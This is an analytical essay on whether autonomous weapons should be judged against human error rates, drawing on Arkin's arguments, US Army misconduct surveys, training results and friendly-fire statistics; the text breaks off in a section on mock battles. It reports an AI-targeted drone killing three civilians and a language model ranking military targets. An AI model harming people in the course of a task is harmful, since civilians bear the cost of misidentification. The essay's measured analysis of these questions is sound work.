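# Comparing human and machine error before delegating lethal decisions

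## The argument for comparing machines with people

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets with no further human action. These weapons make mistakes, but so do the soldiers, sailors and pilots who would otherwise choose what to attack, and some of their mistakes kill civilians or comrades. Should armed forces refuse to give a lethal decision to a machine that errs, if the people who make that decision now err more often? Answering that question requires measuring the error rates of both people and machines in a way that makes them comparable.

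The question is now a practical one. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks and had no link to it in flight. American forces use AI at an earlier stage of an attack. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). States meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to keep discussing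 autonomous weapons until 2028 but did not commit to a binding treaty, ABC News reports in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The article adds that activists there said such weapons had been used in some conflicts but not widely deployed.

### Arkin's argument

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the case for machines in a series of works from the late 2000s onward, partly funded by the US Army Research Office. In 2008 Arkin gave The New York Times the hypothesis that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can", which is reprinted on the publisher's page for Arkin's book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Arkin mostly uses "ethically" to mean in keeping with the laws of war.

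*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, gives the fullest short statement of the argument, starting with why soldiers break the laws of war. In Arkin's view, combat puts them under pressures that few people withstand. Soldiers who have lost friends want revenge. Commanders are often replaced, orders are unclear, training is thin, and superiors want a high body count. Fear and frustration build up, and long exposure to fighting wears down the minds of nearly everyone who survives it. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the law in these conditions, even after training.

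The next step is that a machine need not share these weaknesses. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot in self-defence. A robot has no life to protect, so its commander can let it wait, and lose it if the guess turns out wrong. Engineers can leave out anger. They can also try to avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already expect. Arkin adds some advantages of equipment: future sensors may see more than a soldier does, and a computer can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. A robot working alongside soldiers might also record and report their offences, and so discourage them. (That last advantage needs only a camera. It is a reason to send the robot along and no reason to let it fire.)

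Arkin infers from this that machines, though imperfect, could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and that fewer civilians would die as a result. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he adds that there may be a moral duty to use such machines if they can be built.

Others have made the same claim far less carefully. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said of robot soldiers in 2005: "Will they do a better job than humans? Yes." In the work on the non-combatant, by contrast, Arkin calls the goal attainable "but not soon and not easily", restricts it to narrow, well-defined situations in wars between states, and supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. Writing for UNODA (2017), the United Nations Office for Disarmament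 Affairs, Arkin still expected use in battle to be a decade or two away.

The argument is about what is possible, and does not establish how often machines would make mistakes. A machine need not be afraid, but we cannot infer from this how often it will mistake a farmer with a spade for a man with a rifle. Arkin concedes this when he lists superior target discrimination, especially between combatants and non-combatants, among the "daunting problems" still to solve.

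Another difficulty is that much of the human record Arkin cites concerns misconduct, while the main doubt about machines concerns misidentification. In cases of misconduct, people knew, or could have known, that they were harming someone protected by the law. A robot that never takes revenge may avoid misconduct entirely and still misidentify more people than the soldiers it replaces. Whether civilians are safer depends on the rates of both, and a low rate of one does not establish the rate of the other.

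Arkin's "ethical governor" is software that checks a weapon's decision to attack before the attack is carried out. It holds a set of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when and against whom it may use force). It blocks any attack that would break one of them, and it permits an attack only if a human commander has created an obligation to carry it out. But the governor applies its rules to the output of the sensors and the recognition software. If those have labelled the farmer a rifleman, no prohibition will apply. Arkin's group had tested its prototype in simulation.

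People still make this argument. *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (El País, 2026), a Spanish version of the New York Times report on the Zaporizhzhia strike, says that some experts consider AI weapons that work without human involvement safer, while the Red Cross vehemently opposes them. Some objections do not depend on error rates. *Robots and Respect*, a philosophical reply to Arkin, finds the moral case against autonomous weapons strong enough to support a ban. Ordinary opinion also seems to depend on more than whether a robot follows the rules. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin surveyed 430 people in 2007. Averaged over several military roles, 85% accepted the use of a human soldier, 73% a robot under a soldier's control, and only 51% an autonomous robot, although the question specified that the robot would operate under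 the same rules of engagement as a soldier. The respondents were volunteers and more than half had worked in robotics research, so the percentages are weak evidence about the public at large.

### Two standards that can disagree

Suppose that a navy wants to let a machine decide whether to fire on small boats that approach an anchored ship. In tests (the numbers are invented), crews wrongly attack 8 of every 1,000 harmless boats, and the machine wrongly attacks 3. The navy's regulations forbid any weapon that wrongly attacks more than 1 in 1,000.

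An absolute standard allows a machine to be used only if its own error rate is below a fixed level, so the navy must reject the machine. A comparative standard judges the machine's error rate against that of the people who would otherwise decide, so the navy may accept it, and 5 fewer harmless boats in every 1,000 are attacked. The comparative standard can also be the stricter of the two. If the crew errs only once in 5,000 boats, a machine that errs once in 2,000 meets the fixed limit but fails the comparative standard.

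A navy that applies the absolute standard may reject a machine and keep a crew that does more harm. Under the comparative standard, the result depends on which crew the machine is compared with and the condition that crew is in. A machine that performs worse than a rested, well-drilled crew may perform better than the same crew when it is tired. Poor training also makes a force's machines easier to approve, because it lowers the standard they have to meet.

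Arkin is usually, and reasonably, read as an advocate of the comparative standard, since the "baseline criteria" in the paper on the non-combatant require the machine to outperform humans. Arkin also writes there that existing law forbids using these systems until they can be shown to distinguish adequately between targets and non-targets. A machine has to meet this minimum however badly soldiers perform.

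### Which part of an attack the machine takes over

"The decision to kill" involves several steps. An attack begins when a person or machine detects an object. The next step is to identify it, for example to tell an airliner from a bomber or a soldier from a shepherd. The third is to decide whether to attack, which depends on the law and on orders as well as on what the object is. The last is to fire the weapon, and a missile or drone must also find its way to the target.

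Engineers can hand any of these steps to a machine, and for some weapons they handed over all of them long ago. The US Navy says Phalanx, a gun system that defends ships at close range, can carry out its own "search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment functions". In the Iran campaign, by contrast, Claude reportedly generated and ranked targets, which covers identification and part of deciding.

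It matters where a machine fails, because a test of one step can miss a fault in another. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that the Zaporizhzhia drone failed to clear a building and then exploded near sheltering civilians. On that account, the recognition software may have correctly identified a propane tank. If so, the drone would have passed a laboratory test that used photographs of tanks.

How much a person can still do about an attack is separate from the list of steps. With a person *in the loop*, someone must approve each attack before it happens. With a person *on the loop*, the machine attacks unless someone stops it. With a person *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene after activation. The Zaporizhzhia drone was in this last category, because people had chosen the type of target in advance and had no say afterwards.

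The boundaries between having a human in, on and out of the loop are less firm than the terms suggest. *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of an automatic sentry gun that a commander can switch off. The commander is nominally on the loop, but the gun, like Phalanx or the Israeli missile-defence system Iron Dome, acts so much faster than its supervisor that the power to stop it may be of little use. Definitions also vary. Arkin's chapter for UNODA counts a human as still in the loop, at the highest level, whenever a commander has set the mission, though a stricter definition would place that human outside the loop. The chapter also notes that in 2012 an advisory board told the US Department of Defense to abandon the debate over levels of autonomy.

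Comparing errors is hard without the levels, though. If a person approves a machine's mistaken recommendation, the resulting death counts as an error by the two together. It would be wrong to count it as an unaided human's error, or to assume that the machine alone would have done the same. Anyone who quotes an error rate has to say which arrangement produced it.

### Four outcomes and a denominator

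Each time a person or a machine observes an object and either attacks it or leaves it alone, one of four things happens.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Real and lawful target** | Correct attack | Missed threat |
| **Civilian, friendly or other non-target** | Wrongful engagement | Correct restraint |

A wrongful engagement is an attack on a person or object that was not a lawful or intended target. The most relevant duty in the law of war is distinction, which requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and attack only combatants. It also protects people who have left the fight, such as the wounded and those who surrender, and Arkin calls recognizing them a profound technical challenge. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* gives the example that an algorithm might mistake an innocent movement for a threat. An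 attack on a friendly aircraft is also a wrongful engagement, even though nobody aboard is a civilian.

A missed threat is a failure to engage a real and lawful target that then does or could do harm. The comparison must include missed threats because a weapon that never fires would make no wrongful attacks but would be useless. Arkin accounts for this by requiring that the machine behave better without losing military performance. That requirement is harder to meet than the example of the self-sacrificing robot suggests. A patrol robot that holds its fire when the target is uncertain may risk only itself, but a missile defense battery that does the same puts the people below at risk.

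To compare how careful two forces were, we also need to know how many strikes each made. Thirteen strikes on the wrong target would be one in ten for a force that made 130 strikes, but one in a thousand in the Iran campaign, for which Kane and Chaudhry give a total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

The choice of denominator can matter as much as the errors themselves. Suppose 1,000 objects approach a defended site, 10 of them hostile, and a weapon fires at 8 of the hostile objects and 2 of the harmless ones. Its manufacturer can truthfully report that it attacked 0.2% of the harmless objects it observed (2 of 990), and a critic can truthfully report that 20% of its shots were at harmless objects (2 of 10). If the crew it might replace has exactly the same record, comparing the crew's errors per shot with the machine's errors per harmless object makes the machine look about a hundred times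 better, even though both figures are accurate.

A fair comparison of errors per strike can still miss a rise in harm, because machines also change the number of strikes. The tempo at the start of the Iran campaign was more than twice that at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If AI halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but doubled the number of strikes per day, strikes would hit as many wrong targets each day as before. A commander might still call that an improvement, arguing that the war would end sooner, but people living near the targets might prefer to judge by the number of wrong targets hit each day.

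The comparison requires a human baseline, which is the measured error rate of specified people doing a specified task under specified conditions. A general impression that soldiers behave badly is not enough, nor is a rate from another war or another job. Arkin's main figures for people come from an official survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq about how they treated and viewed civilians.

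## Reading the surveys of soldiers' misconduct

That survey was one of a series. From 2003 the US Army regularly sent a Mental Health Advisory Team to Iraq to find out how its soldiers were coping, mainly through anonymous questionnaires. In 2006 the commander of the coalition forces asked the team to add questions about battlefield ethics, and the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006) reported the answers. The team repeated the questions in 2007. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues searched the literature for *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (2011) and found no earlier specific measure of such conduct that suited Iraq or Afghanistan. Their paper, published in the medical journal *The Lancet*, compares the two surveys and then tests whether training can improve on the results.

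### The questions and the answers

In 2006 the team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. The Associated Press reported in May 2007 that officials had picked the units with the most exposure to combat. The 2007 results cover 2,195 soldiers. The U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008) says that each of eight brigades had to supply 25 soldiers from each of ten companies, including eight line companies, which do most of the fighting. Local commanders and medical staff chose the companies and soldiers to suit the day's missions, so the sample was not random. The team warned that its results did not represent the roughly 138,000 Army soldiers then in Iraq.

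Five of the questions concerned conduct. Three were about the soldier's own behaviour, and two were about whether members of the unit "modify" or "ignore" the rules of engagement in order to accomplish the mission. Further questions covered willingness to report a comrade. Warner and colleagues give these unadjusted results for soldiers:

| | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
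| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged or destroyed property needlessly | 13% | 14% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant needlessly | 6% | 6% |
| Unit "modifies" the rules of engagement | 11% | 8% |
| Unit "ignores" the rules of engagement | 6% | 5% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% |

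After the team adjusted for sex, rank and months deployed, the only statistically significant change in conduct between the two years was that fewer soldiers said their units modified the rules.

The soldiers' own answers in the 2006 survey contradict the account of the results given by Gale Pollock, then the Army's acting surgeon general. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes Pollock as saying that troops who had hostile thoughts about civilians "did not act on them".

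The first three rows of the table give the share of soldiers who admitted doing each act at least once, so a soldier who kicked one man counts the same as one who kicked twenty. Soldiers also judged for themselves whether they had kicked someone "when it was not necessary", and one who thought his kick was justified could honestly answer "never". Warner and colleagues write that the questions were somewhat subjective to encourage honest answers. Fear of punishment may still have kept some soldiers from admitting things, so the true figures for these units are probably higher, if anything.

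The team asked soldiers whether they would report a comrade who had killed an innocent person, but none of the five questions asked whether they had killed anyone themselves. The surveys therefore provide no rate of unlawful killing, either per soldier or per decision to shoot.

These percentages therefore can't be compared with a weapon's error rate. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks 1 in every 1,000 harmless objects it observes, and each weapon of this type observes 1,000 harmless objects during a deployment. If the errors are independent, about 63% of the weapons will make at least one wrongful attack (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). Compared with the 6% of soldiers who admitted hitting or kicking someone, the weapon looks about ten times worse. If we use its error rate per object instead, 0.1%, it looks sixty times better. Neither comparison is valid, even if we ignore the difference in severity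 between a kick and a missile strike. To turn the soldiers' 6% into a rate per encounter, we would need to know how many civilians each soldier met and how often that soldier hit or kicked one. Soldiers could choose answers from "never" to "five times or more", but the published tables reduce these to yes or no and don't give the number of encounters.

The 2006 survey also covered attitudes. According to a summary by the campaign group Human Rights First, 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% of each agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. These answers are alarming, but they are weak evidence about conduct. Psychologists have found only a weak direct link between attitudes and behaviour, which is why the survey team chose in 2007 to analyse what soldiers reported doing.

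### Willingness to report a killing

Press accounts of the 2006 survey gave a higher figure than the 44% in the table. The Associated Press wrote that "a little more than half" of soldiers would report a comrade for killing or wounding an innocent civilian, and Human Rights First gave the figures as 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines. Warner and colleagues do not explain the difference. Missing answers might account for it. The 581 soldiers who said they would report a killing are 44% of the 1,320 in the survey. If about 260 soldiers skipped the question and the Army's original calculation left them out, those 581 would be 55% of the roughly 1,060 who answered.

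Missing answers cannot explain all the differences between the two publications' figures, so the data must also have been processed differently in some other way. The Army's press release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), put the share of soldiers and marines who had needlessly damaged property or hit someone at approximately 10%. Warner and colleagues give 13% of soldiers for property damage alone. Leaving out missing answers raises a percentage, so the Army's figure ought to have been the higher of the two. For the joint figure to be only 10%, almost no marines could have reported either act.

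The Army's report on the 2007 survey put the 2006 share at 45.5%, but this is an estimate for one standard type of soldier, a junior enlisted man nine months into a deployment. The 44% and 41% in the table are safer for comparing the two years, because the same authors calculated both. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that fewer than half of the troops would report a comrade. This seems to contradict the Associated Press, but it refers to the separate question about mistreatment.

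On any of these figures, a large share of soldiers did not say that they would report a killing. That share includes soldiers who chose the middle point on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", as well as those who disagreed. Even so, military investigators mostly learn of an unlawful killing because somebody reports it, so a human baseline built from investigations or convictions is likely to be too low, possibly by a lot.

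### Why the later surveys do not help

The Army's 2009 survey of soldiers in Iraq had a better sample but did not update these figures. The survey team selected platoons at random, as it had recommended after the 2007 survey. But recording each soldier's platoon made the soldiers easier to identify, and review boards were concerned that some answers might incriminate them. The U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) VI Operation Iraqi Freedom 07-09* (2009) explains that the team therefore left out the questions about potential war crimes, along with those about drugs and alcohol.

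The 2009 survey casts some doubt on the earlier ones. Over 30% of the men it sampled from fighting units lived outside their main base practically every day of the month, compared with slightly over 10% in 2007. The survey team suspected that earlier surveys had drawn too heavily on soldiers who were easy to reach on large bases. Such soldiers meet fewer civilians and so have fewer chances to mistreat them, which means the rates in the table may be too low for troops living at small outposts. The rates may also be too high for the Army as a whole, since most of its soldiers were not in fighting units.

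The Army also surveyed 699 soldiers in Afghanistan in 2007, using a nearly identical questionnaire. The U.S. Army Surgeon General's central findings for that country cover mental health, combat, access to care, leadership and suicide, but not misconduct. All the rates given here therefore come from American troops in one war. Rates might be much higher or lower in an army with different training or a different kind of enemy.

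### What goes with misconduct

Arkin's argument depends on the idea that combat wears people down until they do things they would not otherwise do, and the surveys give that idea some support. In 2006, according to Harben, soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels. The same was true of soldiers who had seen heavy combat and of those who screened positive for a mental health problem. The 2007 survey confirmed the link with mental health. Among junior enlisted men with the same time in Iraq and the same weekly hours outside the base, the survey team estimated that 19.1% of those with a mental health problem had needlessly damaged property, compared with 9.9% of those without one.

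Warner and colleagues tested whether soldiers with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a lasting disturbance that can follow traumatic events, are more likely to commit misconduct. They used a checklist to screen 421 soldiers from one brigade for PTSD. Before any adjustment, soldiers who screened positive had 4.22 times the odds of having damaged property or hit someone needlessly. After the researchers adjusted for combat exposure and several other factors, the odds ratio was 1.00, meaning that the two groups had the same odds. PTSD had looked like a cause because soldiers who have been through heavy fighting are more likely both to have PTSD and to mistreat people.

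Combat exposure remained a strong predictor of mistreatment. Each additional point on a 45-point scale of combat experiences multiplied the odds by 1.07, so ten points nearly double them (1.07^10 ≈ 1.97). Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base scored about eleven points higher on average than the rest. The odds ratio for PTSD was exactly 1.00, but only 28 soldiers in the sample admitted mistreatment and only 8 of them screened positive for PTSD, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. Depression came close to statistical significance even after the adjustment, with an odds ratio of 2.88.

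In a later analysis, *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013) examined aggression and particular kinds of combat experience alongside PTSD. They used standardised coefficients, which put different predictors on a common scale so that a larger number means a stronger association. The coefficients were 0.30 for aggression, 0.14 for witnessing atrocities, 0.13 for fighting and 0.04 for PTSD. Like the *Lancet* paper, Wilk and colleagues found that PTSD matters little once the other factors are in the model. They also found that an aggressive state of mind matters more than any of the combat experiences they highlight. The 0.14 for atrocities is harder to interpret. Seeing others commit abuses may make a soldier more likely to commit them, but a soldier in an abusive unit would also have more opportunity to see abuses and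 to join in.

In the 2007 survey, reports of misconduct also varied with time in Iraq, rising over roughly the first nine or ten months of a deployment and then declining. Soldiers saw more combat the longer they stayed, which accounted for the rise but not the decline. For insults, several combat experiences each accounted for the rise on their own, including coming under sniper fire, handling human remains, and facing a threat that the rules of engagement did not allow the soldier to respond to. The number of previous deployments made no difference.

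It is hard to give a single misconduct rate for American soldiers because their exposure to combat varied widely. In the 2007 survey, soldiers in some companies reported an average of about one of the 33 listed combat experiences, while those in others averaged more than twenty. A baseline from a company that sees little combat would be a poor guide to conduct in one that snipers fire on every week.

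The results support Arkin's view that anger and prolonged fighting lead to abuse. But soldiers insult people, kick them and smash their property on patrols and during house searches. Automating a missile battery would not prevent this abuse, because the crew does not commit it while operating the battery. The misconduct in these surveys counts in a machine's favour only if the machine takes over the patrol.

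### Stress and careless work

A few of the 2007 questions are closer to measuring error in the ordinary sense. Soldiers reported whether, in the previous four weeks, stress or emotional problems had limited their ability to do their job, made them work less carefully than usual, or caused a supervisor to worry about their performance. All three became more common as a deployment went on. Unlike the rise in misconduct, this increase did not depend on how much combat the soldiers had seen. Reports of less careful work levelled off and fell slightly after the twelfth month.

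Lack of sleep was associated with the same problems. Soldiers reported sleeping 5.6 hours a day on average, and those who got even one hour less than they felt they needed reported more trouble at work. Junior soldiers who were short of sleep also reported more accidents or mistakes caused by sleepiness that had affected a mission. Officers who were short of sleep did not, and the survey team cautiously suggested that officers may underestimate how tiredness affects them.

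If so, the problem affects every question of this kind, because tired people are poor judges of whether tiredness has made their work worse. The answers suggest that a crew's error rate in the first month of a deployment may underestimate its rate in the twelfth. But measuring how much worse the crew becomes at telling a farmer from a rifleman requires an experiment in which someone counts the mistakes.

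### Can training lower the rate?

After the 2007 survey found no improvement, the general commanding a division in Iraq ordered ethics training for all his soldiers. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Leaders showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, then used a script to lead a discussion of how to treat civilians, when to shoot and why to report abuses. Senior leaders taught those directly below them, who taught the next level down, until everyone had taken part.

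Warner and colleagues assessed the results of the training in an infantry brigade of about 3,500. For the period before the training, they used the 2007 survey, which 397 of the brigade's soldiers answered three or four months into a 15-month deployment. They then surveyed 421 soldiers from the same brigade three or four months after the training. Both groups reported on a period of roughly three months.

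| | Before training (397 soldiers) | After training (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged or destroyed property needlessly | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant needlessly | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreatment | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |

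All of these changes were statistically significant except the fall in hitting and kicking, which could be due to chance. The changes are large for about an hour of film clips and discussion.

However, Warner and colleagues had no similar brigade without the training for comparison, so anything else that changed over those months might explain the improvement. Conduct may improve late in a deployment anyway. The second survey took place ten to twelve months in, and the 2007 survey had found misconduct declining after about month nine. Warner and colleagues reply that across the whole 2007 sample, longer deployments went with more misconduct and less willingness to report it, so the brigade should have got worse.

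The objection and the reply share a weakness, because the 2007 questions covered everything since the soldier arrived in Iraq. A soldier who had damaged a house in the first month would still count as an offender in the last, so in any fixed group the share of offenders can never fall, even if everyone is behaving better. The rise with longer deployments is therefore partly automatic, and the decline after month nine probably reflects something other than better behaviour, such as differences between the units that the team happened to survey at each stage. Neither pattern shows how much misconduct occurs in each three months of a deployment, which we would need to know to judge the training.

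A lull in the fighting seems to me a likelier rival explanation.

Both surveys covered combat since the start of the deployment. At the first survey, 50% of the brigade's soldiers had been attacked or ambushed, and at the second, about seven months later, 51% had. In the 2007 survey as a whole, the estimated share rose from 21.5% in the second month to 52.2% in the ninth. Few soldiers in the brigade seem to have come under attack for the first time in the later months, which suggests that the fighting had eased. The fighting had not stopped, since the share who had fired at the enemy rose from 19% to 26%. The change in fighting matters because combat was the best predictor of misconduct.

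The trained soldiers had also learned which answers their leaders wanted. Warner and colleagues point out that both surveys were anonymous and that the second came months after the training. But only the second group had been trained, and asking soldiers whether they would report a comrade is close to testing whether they remember the lesson. The fall in the share who said they had seen a comrade mistreat someone is harder to dismiss, because soldiers answering that question were not accusing themselves.

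The training probably did some good, but nobody can say how much. Even a modest effect would matter when a force compares people with machines. In the invented navy, crews wrongly attack 8 of every 1,000 harmless boats and the machine wrongly attacks 3. If extra training cut the crews' errors by the same proportion as the brigade's property damage, about 63%, the crews would also wrongly attack about 3 in 1,000, and the machine would lose its advantage. Training people to recognise a fishing boat is a different task from training them not to smash up a house, and it may work better or worse. But if the navy never tries the extra training, it will have compared the machine only with crews who lack it.

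## Counting human misidentification under stress

Friendly fire (or fratricide), a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, gives better evidence of honest mistakes than the abuse of civilians does, because soldiers who kick a civilian or smash up a house generally know whom they are harming. Hardly anyone wants to hit a comrade, so the motive is seldom in doubt. The victims also wear a known uniform, drive known vehicles and carry radios, which should make them easier to recognise than a villager in a guerrilla war. A force that often mistakes its own tanks for the enemy's is unlikely to do better with civilians.

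### Friendly fire as a share of deaths

American weapons killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24%, according to *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress. The Pentagon had at first counted only 11 such deaths. Investigators raised the number after testing for the chemical traces that American munitions leave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Friendly Fire' Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans*. Only American tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, so a quick test could show whether one had hit a wrecked vehicle.

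Investigators rarely had evidence of this kind in earlier wars, but they did after a night battle off Guadalcanal in the Second World War. The crew of the US cruiser *Atlanta* found 19 shell hits stained with green dye, the colour used by another American cruiser, the *San Francisco*.

For decades, military writers put friendly fire at about 2% of casualties. In 1982, Charles Shrader, an Army officer, studied 269 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam and found a slightly lower rate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire*. But a historian can only count incidents that somebody noticed and recorded. In *Friendly Fire*, Sa'adah (1992), an Army doctor, called the 2% figure nonsense and instead used surveys in which medical staff had examined casualties one by one.

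| Survey | Deaths examined | Share due to friendly fire |
|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 99 | 13% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 392 | 15% |
| Bougainville, 1944, autopsies only | 91 | 24% |
| Vietnam, 1967–68, autopsies | 500 | 10% |

These surveys cover particular units in particular campaigns, so they don't give a figure for a whole war. The Vietnam figure is also indirect, because it counts deaths from types of weapon that were almost certainly in American or allied hands, such as the M16 rifle and the Claymore mine. That method misses deaths from weapons that both sides used, and wrongly includes any from captured American rifles. On Bougainville, the autopsies may have revealed cases that the wider survey missed, or the autopsied bodies may not have been typical. Still, the lowest of the four figures is five times the traditional one.

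These percentages all divide by the number of soldiers who died, which depends heavily on the enemy, so none of them is an error rate. Iraqi forces and other causes accounted for 113 of the American combat deaths in 1991. If that number had been ten times higher, the friendly-fire share would have been 3% instead of 24%, even if American crews had made the same mistakes. Some officers preferred to compare the 35 friendly-fire deaths with the 20,000 or more Iraqis killed, which gives less than 0.2%. The Office of Technology Assessment considers neither measure adequate by itself.

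The figures for the 2003 invasion of Iraq have the same problem. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses operations for the US military, attributes 19 of 109 American deaths (17%) to friendly fire. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), two British defence analysts, count the same 19 deaths but give 13.7% because they include 30 fatal accidents in the total.

More than half of those 19 people may have died in one attack. On 23 March 2003, a company of Marines at Nasiriyah came under heavy fire and called for air support. It did not know that another company had crossed a bridge ahead of it, and the pilots of the A-10 attack aircraft that responded were told that no friendly forces were north of that bridge. The aircraft attacked at least eight times in about 20 minutes. According to CNA, American fire killed at least 10 Marines. Without that attack, the American share for the invasion would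 have been about 9%.

British losses were smaller still, so the percentage is even less stable. Gadsden and Outteridge list 14 British deaths as either killed in action or friendly fire, and friendly fire caused 6 of them (43%). But American forces killed at least three of the six, so the figure does not measure how often British soldiers misidentified a target.

### How much of it was misidentification?

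Not all friendly fire results from mistaken identity. The Pentagon's published descriptions of each Gulf War incident, though short, allow a rough division of the 35 deaths by cause. Eleven came from attacks that the Pentagon attributed to incorrect identification. Another eight came from munitions that failed, including one missile that malfunctioned in flight and killed seven Marines. The descriptions give no clear cause for the remaining 16, though five of those deaths occurred in darkness or poor visibility. Misidentification therefore explains between 31% and 77% of the deaths.

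For earlier wars, the US Army sorted 58 friendly-fire cases involving direct fire, in which the shooter aims at a target he can see. It attributed 26% to target misidentification, 45% to failures of coordination and 19% to inexperience, with the rest unknown. The figure for misidentification is low partly because the categories overlap. A gunner who fires at a friendly tank because nobody told him it was there has also misidentified it, but the case could be counted as a failure of coordination.

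Gadsden and Outteridge describe a case from Basra in March 2003 that could be classified in several ways. A British tank commander saw hot spots through his sights, took them for enemy soldiers, and got permission to fire. The shell landed near two other British tanks. A few minutes later, he mistook one of them for an enemy vehicle as it reversed, and fired a second shell that killed two men. The official inquiry found that the crew had not completed the identification procedure correctly. It also found that accurate plotting would have placed the target on the friendly side of a canal, that commanders had not properly briefed changes in unit boundaries, and that planners had not known about a dam that would have helped them give clear orders.

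A team that included Outteridge examined ten incidents from 1991 to 2003 in this way and recorded 200 contributing factors. Only 25 concerned misidentification, while 42 concerned communications and information. The counts support the analysts' conclusion that friendly fire is rarely the direct result of a poor decision at the moment of firing. Because they are counts of factors, not incidents, misidentification may have played a part in more than one incident in eight.

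### The Black Hawk shootdown

In one of the worst cases of misidentification, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. Nobody was shooting at the people who made the mistake. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by congressional investigators, describes what led up to the shootdown.

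The fighters were patrolling a zone where Iraqi aircraft were forbidden to fly. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other planes, knew that the Black Hawks were in the area, but the fighter pilots did not. When the pilots detected two helicopters on radar, they tried to identify them using identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a radio query that a friendly aircraft answers with a coded reply. The pilots said their attempts failed. They reported this twice to the AWACS, and nobody aboard told them about the Black Hawks.

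The rules then required the pilots to identify the helicopters by eye. Each pilot flew past once, at a speed, height and distance that made it unlikely he would see any markings. The lead pilot concluded they were Iraqi Hinds, which are Soviet-designed attack helicopters. The War Zone's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare* points out that the Black Hawks were carrying external fuel tanks, which made them look more like Hinds. The second pilot could not positively identify them but did not tell the lead pilot. Each pilot then fired at one helicopter.

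A second observer ought to make misidentification much rarer. If two pilots each misidentified one friendly helicopter in ten, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same helicopter only once in a hundred. That advantage disappears if the second pilot has doubts but keeps them to himself.

The urgency of combat is hard to blame, because officials from the operation told GAO that they saw no reason for the pilots to hurry. The pilots were supposed to report unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS who had the authority to stop the attack, but they did not. The Air Force's accident board also traced the failure to unclear guidance from headquarters and poor integration of Army helicopters with Air Force operations.

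To turn this disaster into an error rate, we would need to know how many helicopters such pilots had approached and correctly left alone. The rate would also depend on the rules about when to fire. American forces shot down no friendly aeroplanes in the 1991 war. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that they controlled the air so completely that commanders could impose very restrictive rules. Such rules can lead pilots to miss threats. Some critics alleged that strict identification requirements had let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down an American jet, although the Defense Department believed that a missile from the ground had hit it. A low rate of wrongful engagement may therefore mean that pilots recognise aircraft well, or merely that they seldom have permission to shoot.

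### Mistakes in mock battles

Training exercises make it easier to count mistakes and the opportunities to make them. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, visiting units fight mock battles against a resident force that plays the enemy. The guns fire laser pulses, sensors on soldiers and vehicles register the hits, and a computer records what kind of weapon hit each target. The Office of Technology Assessment summarises a RAND study of 83 battalion-sized battles there, which found 18 cases of friendly direct fire, or roughly one for every four or five battles.

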